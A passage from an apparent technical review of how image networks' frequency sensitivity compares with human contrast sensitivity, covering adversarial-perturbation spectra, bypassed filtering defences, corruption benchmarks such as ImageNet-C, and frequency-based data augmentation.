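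Encoders with better masking and matching scores also tended to do better at classification, with absolute correlations of 0.55 to 0.8. The comparison covers only DINOv2, its predecessor DINO and OpenCLIP, and differences in their training data or methods could explain the link.

### Asking for an answer in words

Multimodal language models take a picture and a question and reply in text, so they can be tested without looking inside the network. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* that both earlier readouts add assumptions. Using a trained classifier mixes the classifier's performance with the network's, and using a feature distance means assuming that a larger change in the features corresponds to a more visible pattern.

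Researchers showed models noise images filtered to one frequency at a time and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" They used 160 contrast levels and 25 wordings, with ten images for each combination. For each frequency and wording, they fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers and defined the threshold as the contrast where the curve reached 50 percent.

Across eight open models, the correlation between the average curve and the human CSF ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. The smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models had the highest correlation, and the larger had the lowest. A high correlation means only that the curves have similar shapes. The two models with the highest correlations, 0.86 and 0.84, both had a root-mean-square error of 131.6 in sensitivity, the largest of the eight. Their curves were probably so far below the human one that the error is roughly the height of the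 human curve. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest error, 109.8, but a correlation of only 0.54.

Replacing "pattern" in the question with a synonym such as "texture" could also change a model's answer about the same picture, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. The measured threshold therefore depends on how a model interprets the question as well as on what its visual part detects.

Yes-or-no questions have another weakness, familiar from experiments with people. An observer who says "yes" readily appears more sensitive than a cautious one, even if both see equally well. The researchers' fitted curve assumes that nobody says "yes" at zero contrast, so it can't correct for this. A forced-choice test can correct for it, as in Akbarinia and colleagues' work, where the observer has to pick which of two pictures contains the pattern.

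Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report that a model's contrast sensitivity function predicts its performance on frequency-filtered and adversarial images. This is relevant to premise 3 because it links sensitivity at particular frequencies to failures. But they tested so few models that the link could also come from differences in size, training data or overall ability.

### One network, different answers

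Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared three networks with ten properties of early human vision, including the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) and masking. They measured sensitivity as the Euclidean distance between a network's responses to a pattern and to a plain background. They first presented the results in 2022, before DINOv2 appeared.

The most human-like network was BioMultiLayer, which its designers built from findings in vision science and tuned with experiments on people. Its sensitivity to brightness patterns peaked at about 4 cycles per degree, and its colour curves were low-pass. PerceptNet, trained to predict how people rate damaged pictures, was band-pass for brightness but also for colour, where human sensitivity is low-pass. Bio-U-Net, trained to divide street scenes and other pictures into labelled regions, became more sensitive as brightness patterns got finer. PerceptNet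 and Bio-U-Net have the same encoder design and were tested with the same readout, so the difference between their curves probably comes from the training task and data. This is a problem for the idea that any useful training on natural scenes leads to a human-like CSF.

Neither of these networks reproduced human masking. In PerceptNet, a stronger background pattern sometimes increased the response to the pattern on top of it. The close agreement that Cai and colleagues found for DINOv2 therefore does not extend to all trained networks.

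An October 2026 experiment by Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, reported in *JLD*, shows how much the readout matters when the network stays the same. They tested a small, frozen version of DINOv2, which represents each patch of the picture as 384 numbers after the first of its 12 processing blocks. They computed which combinations of these numbers most affect the network's final output and kept the 64 strongest. They then measured how far gratings shifted these weighted features and, separately, the raw 384 numbers.

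With the weighted features, the network was less sensitive to fine diagonal gratings than to horizontal and vertical ones, as people are. The raw features did not show this effect. The weighting also suppressed fine colour patterns much more strongly. However, at the finest frequency the pixels can represent, the responses to red-green and blue-yellow patterns were still 21 and 27 percent of their peaks, whereas human sensitivity there is close to zero. The weighted features also showed masking, meaning that sensitivity to a grating fell in the textured parts of photographs.

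The networks failed to reproduce the human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) for brightness because their sensitivity peaked at a lower frequency than human sensitivity does. DINOv2 has shown human-like masking and a non-human CSF under two different readouts, which makes both results more credible.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A network has no viewing distance, so researchers choose the number of pixels per degree. Cai et al. used 60, while Hernández-Cámara et al. and Vila-Tomás et al. used 64. Li et al. stretched each network's frequency axis to best match people, and they regard stretching factors from 0.75 to 4.5 as plausible, a sixfold range (about 2.6 octaves).

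The number of pixels assumed per degree of visual angle can decide whether a network's peak sensitivity looks human. On one photograph, Saini and colleagues found that sensitivity to brightness patterns peaked at one-eighth of a cycle per pixel. At 60 pixels per degree, this is 7.5 cycles per degree, well above the human peak of 2 to 4. At 30 pixels per degree, it is 3.75, within the human range. Changing this scale moves the sensitivity curve but doesn't alter its width in octaves, so the width and the steepness of the fall on each side are safer to compare than the position of the peak. Researchers should also use the same scale for all networks in a comparison, and choose it before they see how well the networks match human sensitivity.

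The contrast of the test images also affects comparisons with people. Li and colleagues used gratings with contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6 because leftover noise would have swamped fainter ones. People can detect some gratings at about 0.005, so even the weakest was about 14 times the lowest human threshold. Vila-Tomás and colleagues used a contrast of 0.05 at every frequency. At such levels, people perceive contrast more evenly across frequencies than the CSF suggests, so a network that matches the CSF at these contrasts may differ from people. A fair test would measure threshold and above-threshold responses separately and compare each with the corresponding human data.

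The pattern's size, brightness, colour and distance from the centre of gaze also have to match the human experiment. Researchers can use Ashraf and colleagues' model to compute the right human curve for the pictures they give to a network.

To read out whether each network detects a grating, the researcher could use the same forced-choice test, with a fixed amount of noise in the pictures. Without noise, even a tiny change in the features could reveal the grating, and the threshold would depend mainly on the precision of the arithmetic. Running the test on raw pixels and on untrained networks would show how much of the contrast sensitivity curve comes from the readout. Reporting results from every layer would prevent the researcher from picking only the layer with the most human-like curve.

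These controls would show whether a network has a human-like CSF, but not whether natural scenes or the limits of the eye produced it. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a classifier on the same photographs, adding the blur and noise of a human eye for one copy only, and test both on clean gratings. If only the copy trained with blur and noise developed a human-like curve, the cause would be these defects of the eye, which are absent when ordinary networks are trained.

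## Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

According to Premise 3, networks fail on perturbed images because of the fine detail they use. The strongest version of this claim is that adversarial perturbations themselves lie in high frequencies, where networks respond to them and people don't notice them. If so, a filter that removed fine detail would also remove the attack.

The claim that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency looked plausible for several reasons. The perturbations are nearly invisible and tend to look like fine grain when magnified. Guo, Frank and Weinberger write in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) that attacks allowed to make any change almost always produce a high-frequency one. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites similar findings for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many pictures.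 Blurring or compressing the pictures also seemed to stop some early attacks.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the success of blurring doesn't show that attacks need high frequencies. They add that researchers can't run the opposite test by blocking low frequencies, because that also removes much of the information about the label.

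### A nearly flat spectrum

When Yin and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD, the energy of the perturbations was spread almost evenly over all frequencies. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar spread on CIFAR-10 with a different attack.

Yin and colleagues still call these perturbations high-frequency, in the same relative sense as random pixel noise. If a photograph follows the 1/f law, a flat perturbation's strength relative to the photograph is eight times as great at 16 cycles per image as at 2. But the strong claim holds only if the perturbations have little energy at low frequencies, and in these a typical low-frequency wave is about as strong as a typical high-frequency one.

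Random pixel noise has a flat spectrum too, but networks tolerate far more of it, so the spectrum can't explain why an adversarial perturbation does so much damage. The explanation must involve how the perturbation's frequency components line up with each other and with the image, which a chart of average amplitudes doesn't show.

### Why compression failed as a defence

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into waves and rounds their strengths, usually more coarsely for finer waves. Several groups proposed it as a defence, assuming it would erase the perturbation and leave the picture mostly intact.

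Low-pass filtering is a reasonable defence against an attacker who ignores it. In a 224-pixel picture, a filter that keeps only the frequencies below 28 cycles per image keeps about 5 percent of the coefficients. It removes about 95 percent of the energy of a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies but, under the 1/f² law, only about 30 percent of the photograph's. An attacker who knows or guesses that there is a filter can put the whole perturbation below the cutoff. Yin and colleagues predicted that this would work, because their heat maps showed that a normally trained network is fragile at all but the very lowest frequencies. Those maps used clearly visible waves, however, so the prediction needed a test with smaller changes.

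Guo and colleagues provided one. They attacked an ImageNet network while restricting the perturbation to a square block of the lowest frequencies. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that describes a picture with cosine waves only. The last column below converts their average squared errors into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel, in brightness steps out of 255:

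| Share of coefficients the attack could change | Pictures misclassified | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.3 steps |
| 1/64 | 100% | 2.1 steps |
| 1/256 | 95.5% | 3.2 steps |
| 1/1,024 | 56.0% | 3.2 steps |

When the perturbation uses 1/64 of the coefficients, it contains no frequencies above 14 cycles per image along the rows and columns. At 60 pixels per degree, this limit is 3.8 cycles per degree, near the peak of human contrast sensitivity. Guo and colleagues describe the perturbations in their example as imperceptible, though they didn't test this with viewers. If this is right, people miss the perturbations because they are faint, even though people see those frequencies well.

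The table also gives a rough idea of how the network's sensitivity varies with frequency. For a small change, the score of the right answer falls roughly in proportion to the gradient. If the right answer leads by m, and g_S is the part of the gradient that belongs to a set of waves S, the shortest perturbation made only from those waves has a length of about

$$\lVert\delta_S\rVert\approx\frac{m}{\lVert g_S\rVert}$$

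If a network were equally sensitive to every wave, the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients would hold 1/64 of its squared gradient, and restricting the attack to them would multiply the squared error by 64. In the experiment, the squared error rose only 2.5 times. By this estimate, those coefficients hold about 40 percent of the squared gradient, so this ImageNet network is far more sensitive to a coarse wave than to a fine one of the same strength. The estimate is rough because real networks aren't linear and the errors are averages over many pictures, but the gap between 2.5 and 64 is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

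Guo and colleagues also attacked a network that had its input JPEG-compressed first, using only the network's outputs to guide the attacks. An attack that used all frequencies made no progress. One restricted to low frequencies succeeded with a typical change of about 8 steps per pixel, and it didn't require knowing which defence was in place. This result supports Wang's warning that an attacker who searched differently might get past an input filter.

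### Low frequencies or just fewer of them

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether restricted attacks succeed because they have fewer combinations to search. They gave each attack the same number of coefficients, taken from the low, middle or high frequencies or selected at random. The low-frequency attacks did best throughout, so the size of the search space doesn't account for their success.

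Their targets included the four leading defences from a 2017 competition, each of which cleaned up the picture before passing it to adversarially trained networks. These defences were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an undefended network. The winning defence, a trained noise remover, gave no extra protection. The defences had apparently worked because the usual attacks put much of their energy into higher frequencies.

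Low-frequency attacks did worse than unrestricted ones against undefended networks. This is expected because an undefended network has weaknesses at many frequencies, and a low-frequency attack can exploit only some of them.

Sharma and colleagues also found that low-frequency perturbations were visible when each pixel could change by 16 steps, whereas unrestricted ones at the same limit were not. Limiting pixel changes therefore doesn't reliably limit visibility. A weaker claim could still be true, that an attacker who must stay invisible will favour high frequencies because larger changes can go unseen there. An attack limited by the human detection threshold at each frequency, instead of by pixel steps, would test this. Even low-frequency perturbations can be hard to see when the changes are smaller. Maiya and colleagues allowed 4 steps on ImageNet and judged their perturbations imperceptible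 from example pictures.

### Different datasets, different frequencies

Maiya and colleagues argue that whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the dataset. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and calculated which frequencies in the perturbation most affected the network's output. These frequencies were mainly high for CIFAR-10 and low to middle for the other two. The pattern held for a second network design, for attacks that limited the total change, and when they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures.

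The CIFAR-10 result does not necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues' flat spectrum, because Yin and colleagues plotted the perturbation itself, while Maiya and colleagues plotted the gradient of the network's output. Maiya and colleagues also adjusted the contrast of their maps by histogram equalisation, which can make a slight slope look steep.

On normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, attacks restricted to a single frequency succeeded more often when that frequency was high than when it was low. The ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks didn't follow this pattern.

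Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and trained networks on pictures with a random 90 percent of the lowest band removed. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 2 percent on CIFAR-10, 10 percent on TinyImageNet and 35 percent on ImageNet. These figures bear on premise 1 and don't measure perturbations, but they fit the idea that ImageNet networks depend more on low frequencies.

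"Low" frequency may also mean something different for each dataset. Maiya and colleagues number their frequencies from 0 to 63, following JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks. If they also apply the transform block by block, the lowest band extends up to about one cycle every 4 pixels, which is 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and 56 across a 224-pixel ImageNet image. For ImageNet, that band would include all the frequencies that Subramanian and colleagues found people use to recognise objects. An ImageNet perturbation could then count as low-frequency and still contain detail that is fine by human standards.

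### Margins follow the training data

Comparing datasets can't show that the data cause the difference, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in many ways. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, changed the data directly. They measured a network's margin, the length of the smallest change that alters its answer F(x), using only changes from a chosen set of directions S:

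$$\text{margin}_S(x)=\min_{\delta\in S}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

A small margin in a direction means that the network is easy to fool in that direction. The first test used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the rest held random noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 in a set of three directions unrelated to the label, so the network had become nearly insensitive to changes that carried no information.

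The researchers also measured margins for real pictures, using equal-sized blocks of DCT waves from coarse to fine. On ImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits), margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were nearly even. The researchers then swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks on the swapped pictures. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though the new curves weren't exact mirror images of the old ones. The network design and training method were the same, so the change in the data must have moved the margins.

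They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with frequencies above about 8 cycles per image removed. Its margins at high frequencies became very large, yet its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only about 3 points lower. An ordinary network scored 27 percent on the low-passed pictures. As in Jo and Bengio's experiment, ordinary training had made the network depend on fine detail that it mostly didn't need. Here, that dependence also made the network easier to fool at high frequencies.

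The invented classifier described earlier was sensitive to waves that never appeared in its training data. These experiments suggest that real networks are less prone to this, since they become hard to fool in directions that contain no useful information. This finding supports a general form of premise 3, that attacks work through information the network uses. But the ImageNet result counts against the narrower form, that attacks work through fine detail, because the network is easiest to fool at low frequencies.

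### Training networks to agree with filtered copies

If the use of fine detail caused the failures, a network that relied on coarse detail should be harder to attack. Bernhard and colleagues tested this by adding penalties to the usual training error E:

$$E+\lambda_1\lVert f(x)-f(x_l)\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert f(x)-f(x_h)\rVert^2$$

Here f gives the network's scores for the classes, x_l and x_h are low-passed and high-passed copies of the picture, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The first penalty pushes the network to give the same scores when fine detail is missing, and the second does the same for coarse detail. They trained networks with several cutoffs and attacked them with PGD, allowing a change of about 8 steps per pixel. The best accuracy under attack was:

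| Dataset | Low-pass penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet (ten groups of classes) | 0% | 36% |

On its own, the low-pass penalty helped only on SVHN, where an ordinary network already relied mainly on coarse detail and was insensitive to very fine waves. On Small ImageNet, it helped only when combined with the penalty that made the network also use fine detail. These results are the opposite of what the strong claim predicts. But they vary a great deal with the cutoff. On SVHN, a cutoff of 6 cycles per image gave 41 percent and a cutoff of 10 gave nothing, so the best scores probably overstate how well the method would work in general.

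### Attacks confined to one band

The most detailed comparison of frequency bands comes from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked an ordinary ImageNet network, which was about 73 percent accurate on clean pictures, in one band at a time. They also trained a separate network on each band alone and attacked it in the same band:

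| Band, in cycles per image | Ordinary network, attacked | Trained on this band only, not attacked | Trained on this band only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 17.5% | 58.6% | 0.3% |
| 15–30 | 4.8% | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| 30–45 | 5.2% | 59.8% | 0.0% |
| 45–60 | 5.1% | 59.5% | 0.0% |
| 60–75 | 3.6% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| 75–90 | 3.0% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| 90–105 | 3.9% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| 105–120 | 6.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

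An attack in any of these bands defeated the ordinary network on most pictures. The lowest band did the least damage, but it has only about a thirteenth as many coefficients as the band from 90 to 105, so the attacker had far fewer values to change. The last column is even stronger evidence against the strong claim. A network that had never received anything above 15 cycles per image failed almost completely when attacked below that limit, so it can't have failed because it had learned to use fine detail.

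These attacks limited the change to each pixel, and the rounding and clipping this involves spread some energy into other frequency bands. An attack on low frequencies may therefore have gained something from higher ones. Zhang and colleagues also built a version without this leak and used it on pictures that the network could classify from low frequencies alone. After the attack, the network was still right when they showed it only the low frequencies of the altered picture, but it went wrong as they restored the higher ones. This happened even when the attack had changed only low frequencies.

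The study concludes that high-frequency features dominate the decision and that an attack at any frequency can disturb them. This is its best evidence for premise 3, and it would mean that a coarse perturbation can work by disrupting how the network handles fine detail. But the study used pictures chosen for their stable low-frequency features. The attack was also computed for the complete picture, and a perturbation often loses its effect when the picture around it changes. Attacking the low-passed pictures directly would show whether their coarse features are robust, and the results from networks trained on low frequencies alone suggest that they may not be.

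### Reading a perturbation spectrum

A perturbation spectrum shows how one attack divided its energy across frequencies on one network, and it can mislead about where that network is weakest. Guo and colleagues' figures give an estimate that the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the coefficients hold 40 percent of the squared gradient. The shortest unrestricted perturbation follows the gradient, so it would put the other 60 percent of its energy into finer waves. It would be mostly high-frequency in total energy but strongest at low frequencies, because the average wave inside the low-frequency block would have about 40 times as much energy as the average wave outside it.

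A perturbation's frequencies also depend on how the attacker is limited. A limit on the total change allows the perturbation's energy to be distributed across frequencies as the gradient's is, whereas a limit on each pixel shifts some of it to higher frequencies, as in the earlier example of a sine wave turned into a square wave.

The spectrum of adversarial perturbations also changes with the network, even on the same dataset. When Bernhard and colleagues trained a network on low-passed CIFAR-10 pictures, its perturbations concentrated at low frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise attributes the spectrum to both the dataset and the network's frequency bias. The same paper reports that perturbations for CIFAR-10 still did considerable harm after low-pass or high-pass filtering, so neither half of the spectrum was essential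 to the attack.

In May 2026, Shao and colleagues published spectra of adversarial perturbations for small convolutional networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes. Power rose towards high frequencies, but summing over rings could produce that rise by itself, so the differences between the networks are more informative. They had trained some of the networks to imitate activity in areas of the human visual system, which made them more robust. Networks were more robust when more of the perturbation's power lay between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But robustness fell in the networks they trained to favour that band directly, so the correlation doesn't show what made the other networks robust.

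These measurements come mainly from networks that were each trained on a single labelled dataset. If the training data shape the spectrum as strongly as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' swapping experiment suggests, the results may not hold for large models pretrained on much broader collections of pictures and captions. Testing such a model with several attacks and both kinds of limit would provide a useful comparison.

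## Image corruptions and data augmentation

Premise 3 attributes networks' failures to their use of fine detail. If this is right, teaching a network to ignore fine detail should help with ordinary damage, such as noise or fog, when the damage is mostly high-frequency, but not when it is mostly low-frequency.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C to measure how image classifiers fail on corrupted images. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. They treated human vision as the standard to reach, on the grounds that snow, blur and pixelation don't confuse it.

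### The spectrum of a corruption

To find a corruption's spectrum, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean picture X from the damaged picture C(X), take the Fourier transform of the difference, and average the amplitudes over many pictures. They also compute the share of the difference's energy that lies at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here H is a high-pass filter. Noise scores high because it adds fine grain. Blur also scores high because the difference between the original and blurred images is the detail that the blur removed. Fog and reduced contrast score low.

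A low score doesn't mean that a corruption leaves fine detail alone. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's average brightness by the same proportion. If the contrast is halved, the difference is

$$C(X)-X=-\tfrac{1}{2}(X-\bar{X})$$

where X̄ is the average. This is a faint negative of the photograph, so it has the photograph's own spectrum and most of its energy is at low frequencies. Yet the corruption has weakened every wave by half, fine ones included.

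The filter is also crude. For CIFAR-10, it keeps only waves with at least 3 cycles both down and across the picture, so it counts even the finest vertical stripes as low-frequency. Noise with equal power at every frequency scores about 71 percent. The score can separate noise from fog, but small differences in score between corruptions mean little.

### What training on noise gains and loses

Data augmentation means altering the training pictures while keeping their labels. In Gaussian-noise augmentation, the alteration is random pixel noise. Yin and colleagues compared a network trained this way with an ordinary one, with one that received only low-passed pictures, and with one trained using AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search had chosen to raise accuracy on clean pictures. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in percent and averaged over the five severities,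 was:

| Damage | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Low-passed input | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 74 | 78 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57 | 80 | 88 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 86 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 92 | 71 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
| Reduced contrast | 82 | 57 | 69 | 95 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light, from 68 to 92 percent, but lowered accuracy on fog from 90 to 72 percent and on reduced contrast from 82 to 57 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the network relying more on low-frequency information, which makes it more vulnerable to low-frequency damage. Consistent with this, when they added noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

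The low-pass filter gives a more direct test because it controls which frequencies reach the network. It raised accuracy on every kind of blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts. The reverse also held on ImageNet, where a filter that removed only average brightness and purely horizontal or vertical waves raised accuracy on fog from 57 to 65 percent and on reduced contrast from 44 to 49, but lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45 to 40. But on CIFAR-10, the equivalent filter lowered accuracy on every corruption.

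The explanation works less well for noise. The low-pass filter blocks about 78 percent of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies, yet it raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for noise training. Ignoring fine detail therefore accounts for only part of the benefit of noise training, which probably also teaches a network to cope with the noise that remains at low frequencies. A shift towards low frequencies also does not explain why noise training helped with frosted-glass blur but hurt with motion blur.

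### Mean corruption error

Researchers usually summarise these results as a mean corruption error (mCE). They divide a network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error on the same corruption, then average the ratios:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

E is the error rate on corruption k at severity s, f is the network, f₀ is the baseline, and K is the number of corruptions. Papers normally multiply the result by 100, so the baseline scores 100. Lower scores are better.

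With the ordinary network as the baseline, the noise-trained network had an mCE of 98 and AutoAugment had 64. Noise training raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 77 to 83 percent but left mCE close to the baseline's 100, because mCE averages the ratios of a network's error to the baseline's error on each type of corruption. It cut the error on shot noise to a quarter of its former size, but nearly tripled the error on fog, which had been only 10 percent. A network's mCE therefore rises sharply when it loses accuracy on corruptions that the baseline handled well.

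Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations to avoid training on the test corruptions, and it still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Because it helped with both noise and fog, the trade-off between robustness to high-frequency and low-frequency corruptions is not inevitable.

ImageNet-C scores usually use AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, as the baseline, so they can't be compared with the scores above. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, while a later paper by Hendrycks and others reports 80.6, so a gap of a few points between papers may come from differences in set-up.

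### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If a corruption's spectrum determined which networks could withstand it, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", a random mixture of waves in which each wave has the typical strength that it has in the fog corruption. Training on fog noise did make the network less sensitive to coarse waves, according to its Fourier heat map. But its accuracy on the fog corruption fell at every severity:

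| Fog severity | Ordinary network | Trained on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Fog noise and fog differ in phase, which an average spectrum leaves out. Fog noise covers the picture with random light and dark blotches. Fog adds a pale layer and lowers the scene's contrast, so much of the change depends on the picture itself, and the outlines stay in place. The two may even call for opposite responses. Training on fog noise can encourage a network to rely less on coarse patterns, whereas in fog it needs to rely heavily on coarse patterns that have become faint.

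Yin and colleagues suggest another reason. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse detail. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why other low-frequency augmentation works. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained a network further on pictures with altered contrast. Its accuracy on fog, frost and brightness changes improved, and its error on clean pictures stayed at 11.8 percent.

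Training with contrast changes helped networks handle fog, but training with fog noise made them worse at it, even though both alterations are low-frequency. The experiments used different datasets and starting networks, but the opposite results suggest that the structure of a corruption matters more than its frequency spectrum. Contrast training also helped with some kinds of noise but made networks worse at handling blur, although both count as high-frequency corruptions.

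### Varied augmentation and added waves

AutoAugment's success encouraged researchers to vary the training pictures more widely. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) passes each picture through three random chains of simple operations, such as rotation or reducing the number of brightness levels, then blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and two altered versions. It leaves out noise, blur, brightness and contrast operations because ImageNet-C tests those. For a ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error on clean pictures from 23.9 to 22.4 percent.

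On CIFAR-10, the network's heat map also improved. The network stayed robust to coarse waves and became much more robust to medium and fine ones, although none of the operations was designed to target a frequency. Its lower sensitivity to waves may have made it more robust to corruptions, or more varied training may have caused both.

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, shed light on this by adding single waves to AugMix's list of operations. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

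| Error on CIFAR-10 | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all added waves (norm 2) | 28% | 9% |
| Worst single wave (norm 2) | 83% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10.9% | 9.9% |

The error under added waves fell by two-thirds, but the error on common corruptions fell by only one point, so sensitivity to individual waves probably didn't cause most of the remaining errors on corrupted images. Training with waves helped more without AugMix's other operations, cutting the CIFAR-10-C error from 27.0 to 18.1 percent. It apparently provides much of the same benefit as other varied training.

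However, accuracy fell on images with reduced contrast and on those with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The error on clean pictures rose from 24.2 to 24.9 percent on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to waves in one part of the spectrum reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those waves.

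*Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) describes a method that adds a separate wave, with random frequency, direction and strength, to each colour channel of a training picture. The network keeps separate normalisation statistics for these pictures because they look so unlike ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, the method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 68.0 and raised its clean accuracy from 75.6 to 76.5 percent. It takes about twice the computation of standard training, far less than some rival methods need.

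The gains were smaller for ResNet-18, a shallower network. Its mCE fell from 84.7 to 81.0, and its clean accuracy dropped by 0.7 points. The gains also depended on treating the altered pictures separately, not just on exposing the network to waves at all frequencies. When Vaish and colleagues mixed pictures with added waves into ordinary training, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only from 32.9 to 33.3 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for the full method.

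### Combining networks with different biases

Saikia and colleagues accept that a single network faces the trade-off, and try to avoid it by averaging the predictions of two networks. Both start from AugMix. One then trains on noise and blur to withstand high-frequency corruptions, and the other on contrast changes to withstand low-frequency corruptions.

The network for high-frequency damage also gets a penalty on the total variation of its first layer's output, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values:

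$$\text{TV}(z)=\sum_{r,c}\Big(|z_{r,c}-z_{r,c+1}|+|z_{r,c}-z_{r+1,c}|\Big)$$

Here r and c are the row and column indices of the output z. The penalty discourages rapid changes from one position to the next. It resembles the kernel smoothing that Wang and colleagues tried, but it acts during training, so the later layers can adapt. When Saikia and colleagues added the penalty to AugMix in a single network, the average error on corrupted pictures fell from 40.9 to 35.9 percent, but the error on clean pictures rose from 11.8 to 14.8 percent.

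They compared several pairs of networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Pair of networks | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Two AugMix networks | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both also trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| One trained on noise and blur, the other on contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| Same as above, with the smoothing penalty on one | 11.7% | 25.9% |

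Most of the improvement came from training on images with added noise, blur and contrast changes, all of which ImageNet-C tests. Dividing these corruptions between two networks by frequency added only another 0.6 points and lowered performance on clean images by 0.4 points. The smoothing penalty added a further 2.5 points. The method works, but the table gives little evidence that specialising by frequency is the reason.

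The benefit did extend to photographs of roads in real fog and snow. With these additions, the error fell from 19.0 to 17.7 percent in fog and from 13.5 to 10.6 percent in snow, compared with a pair of networks without them. The error barely changed in rain.

### Predicting accuracy on new photographs

Accuracy can also drop on undamaged pictures collected later, such as those in CIFAR-10.1, a test set built by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) compared the average spectra of the two sets class by class and found that they differ mostly at low frequencies, as images do after a change in brightness or contrast. Damage to fine detail is therefore an unlikely cause of the lost accuracy, although average spectra can't rule it out.

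They also asked which properties of a network predict its accuracy on altered or newly collected pictures. For one measure, they kept a photograph's phases, which carry most of its recognisable structure, and gradually replaced its amplitudes with those of another photograph. They then recorded how soon the network's answer changed and how erratically its predictions varied along the way.

For 33 versions of CLIP, a caption-matching model like OpenCLIP, these measures often explained at least 90 percent of the variance in accuracy, more than accuracy on ordinary test pictures did. The test sets included ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet. But the 33 versions are blends of the original and further-trained weights of only three networks. Any property that changes steadily as the blend shifts from the original weights to the further-trained ones would probably correlate with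 accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from 33 independent networks.

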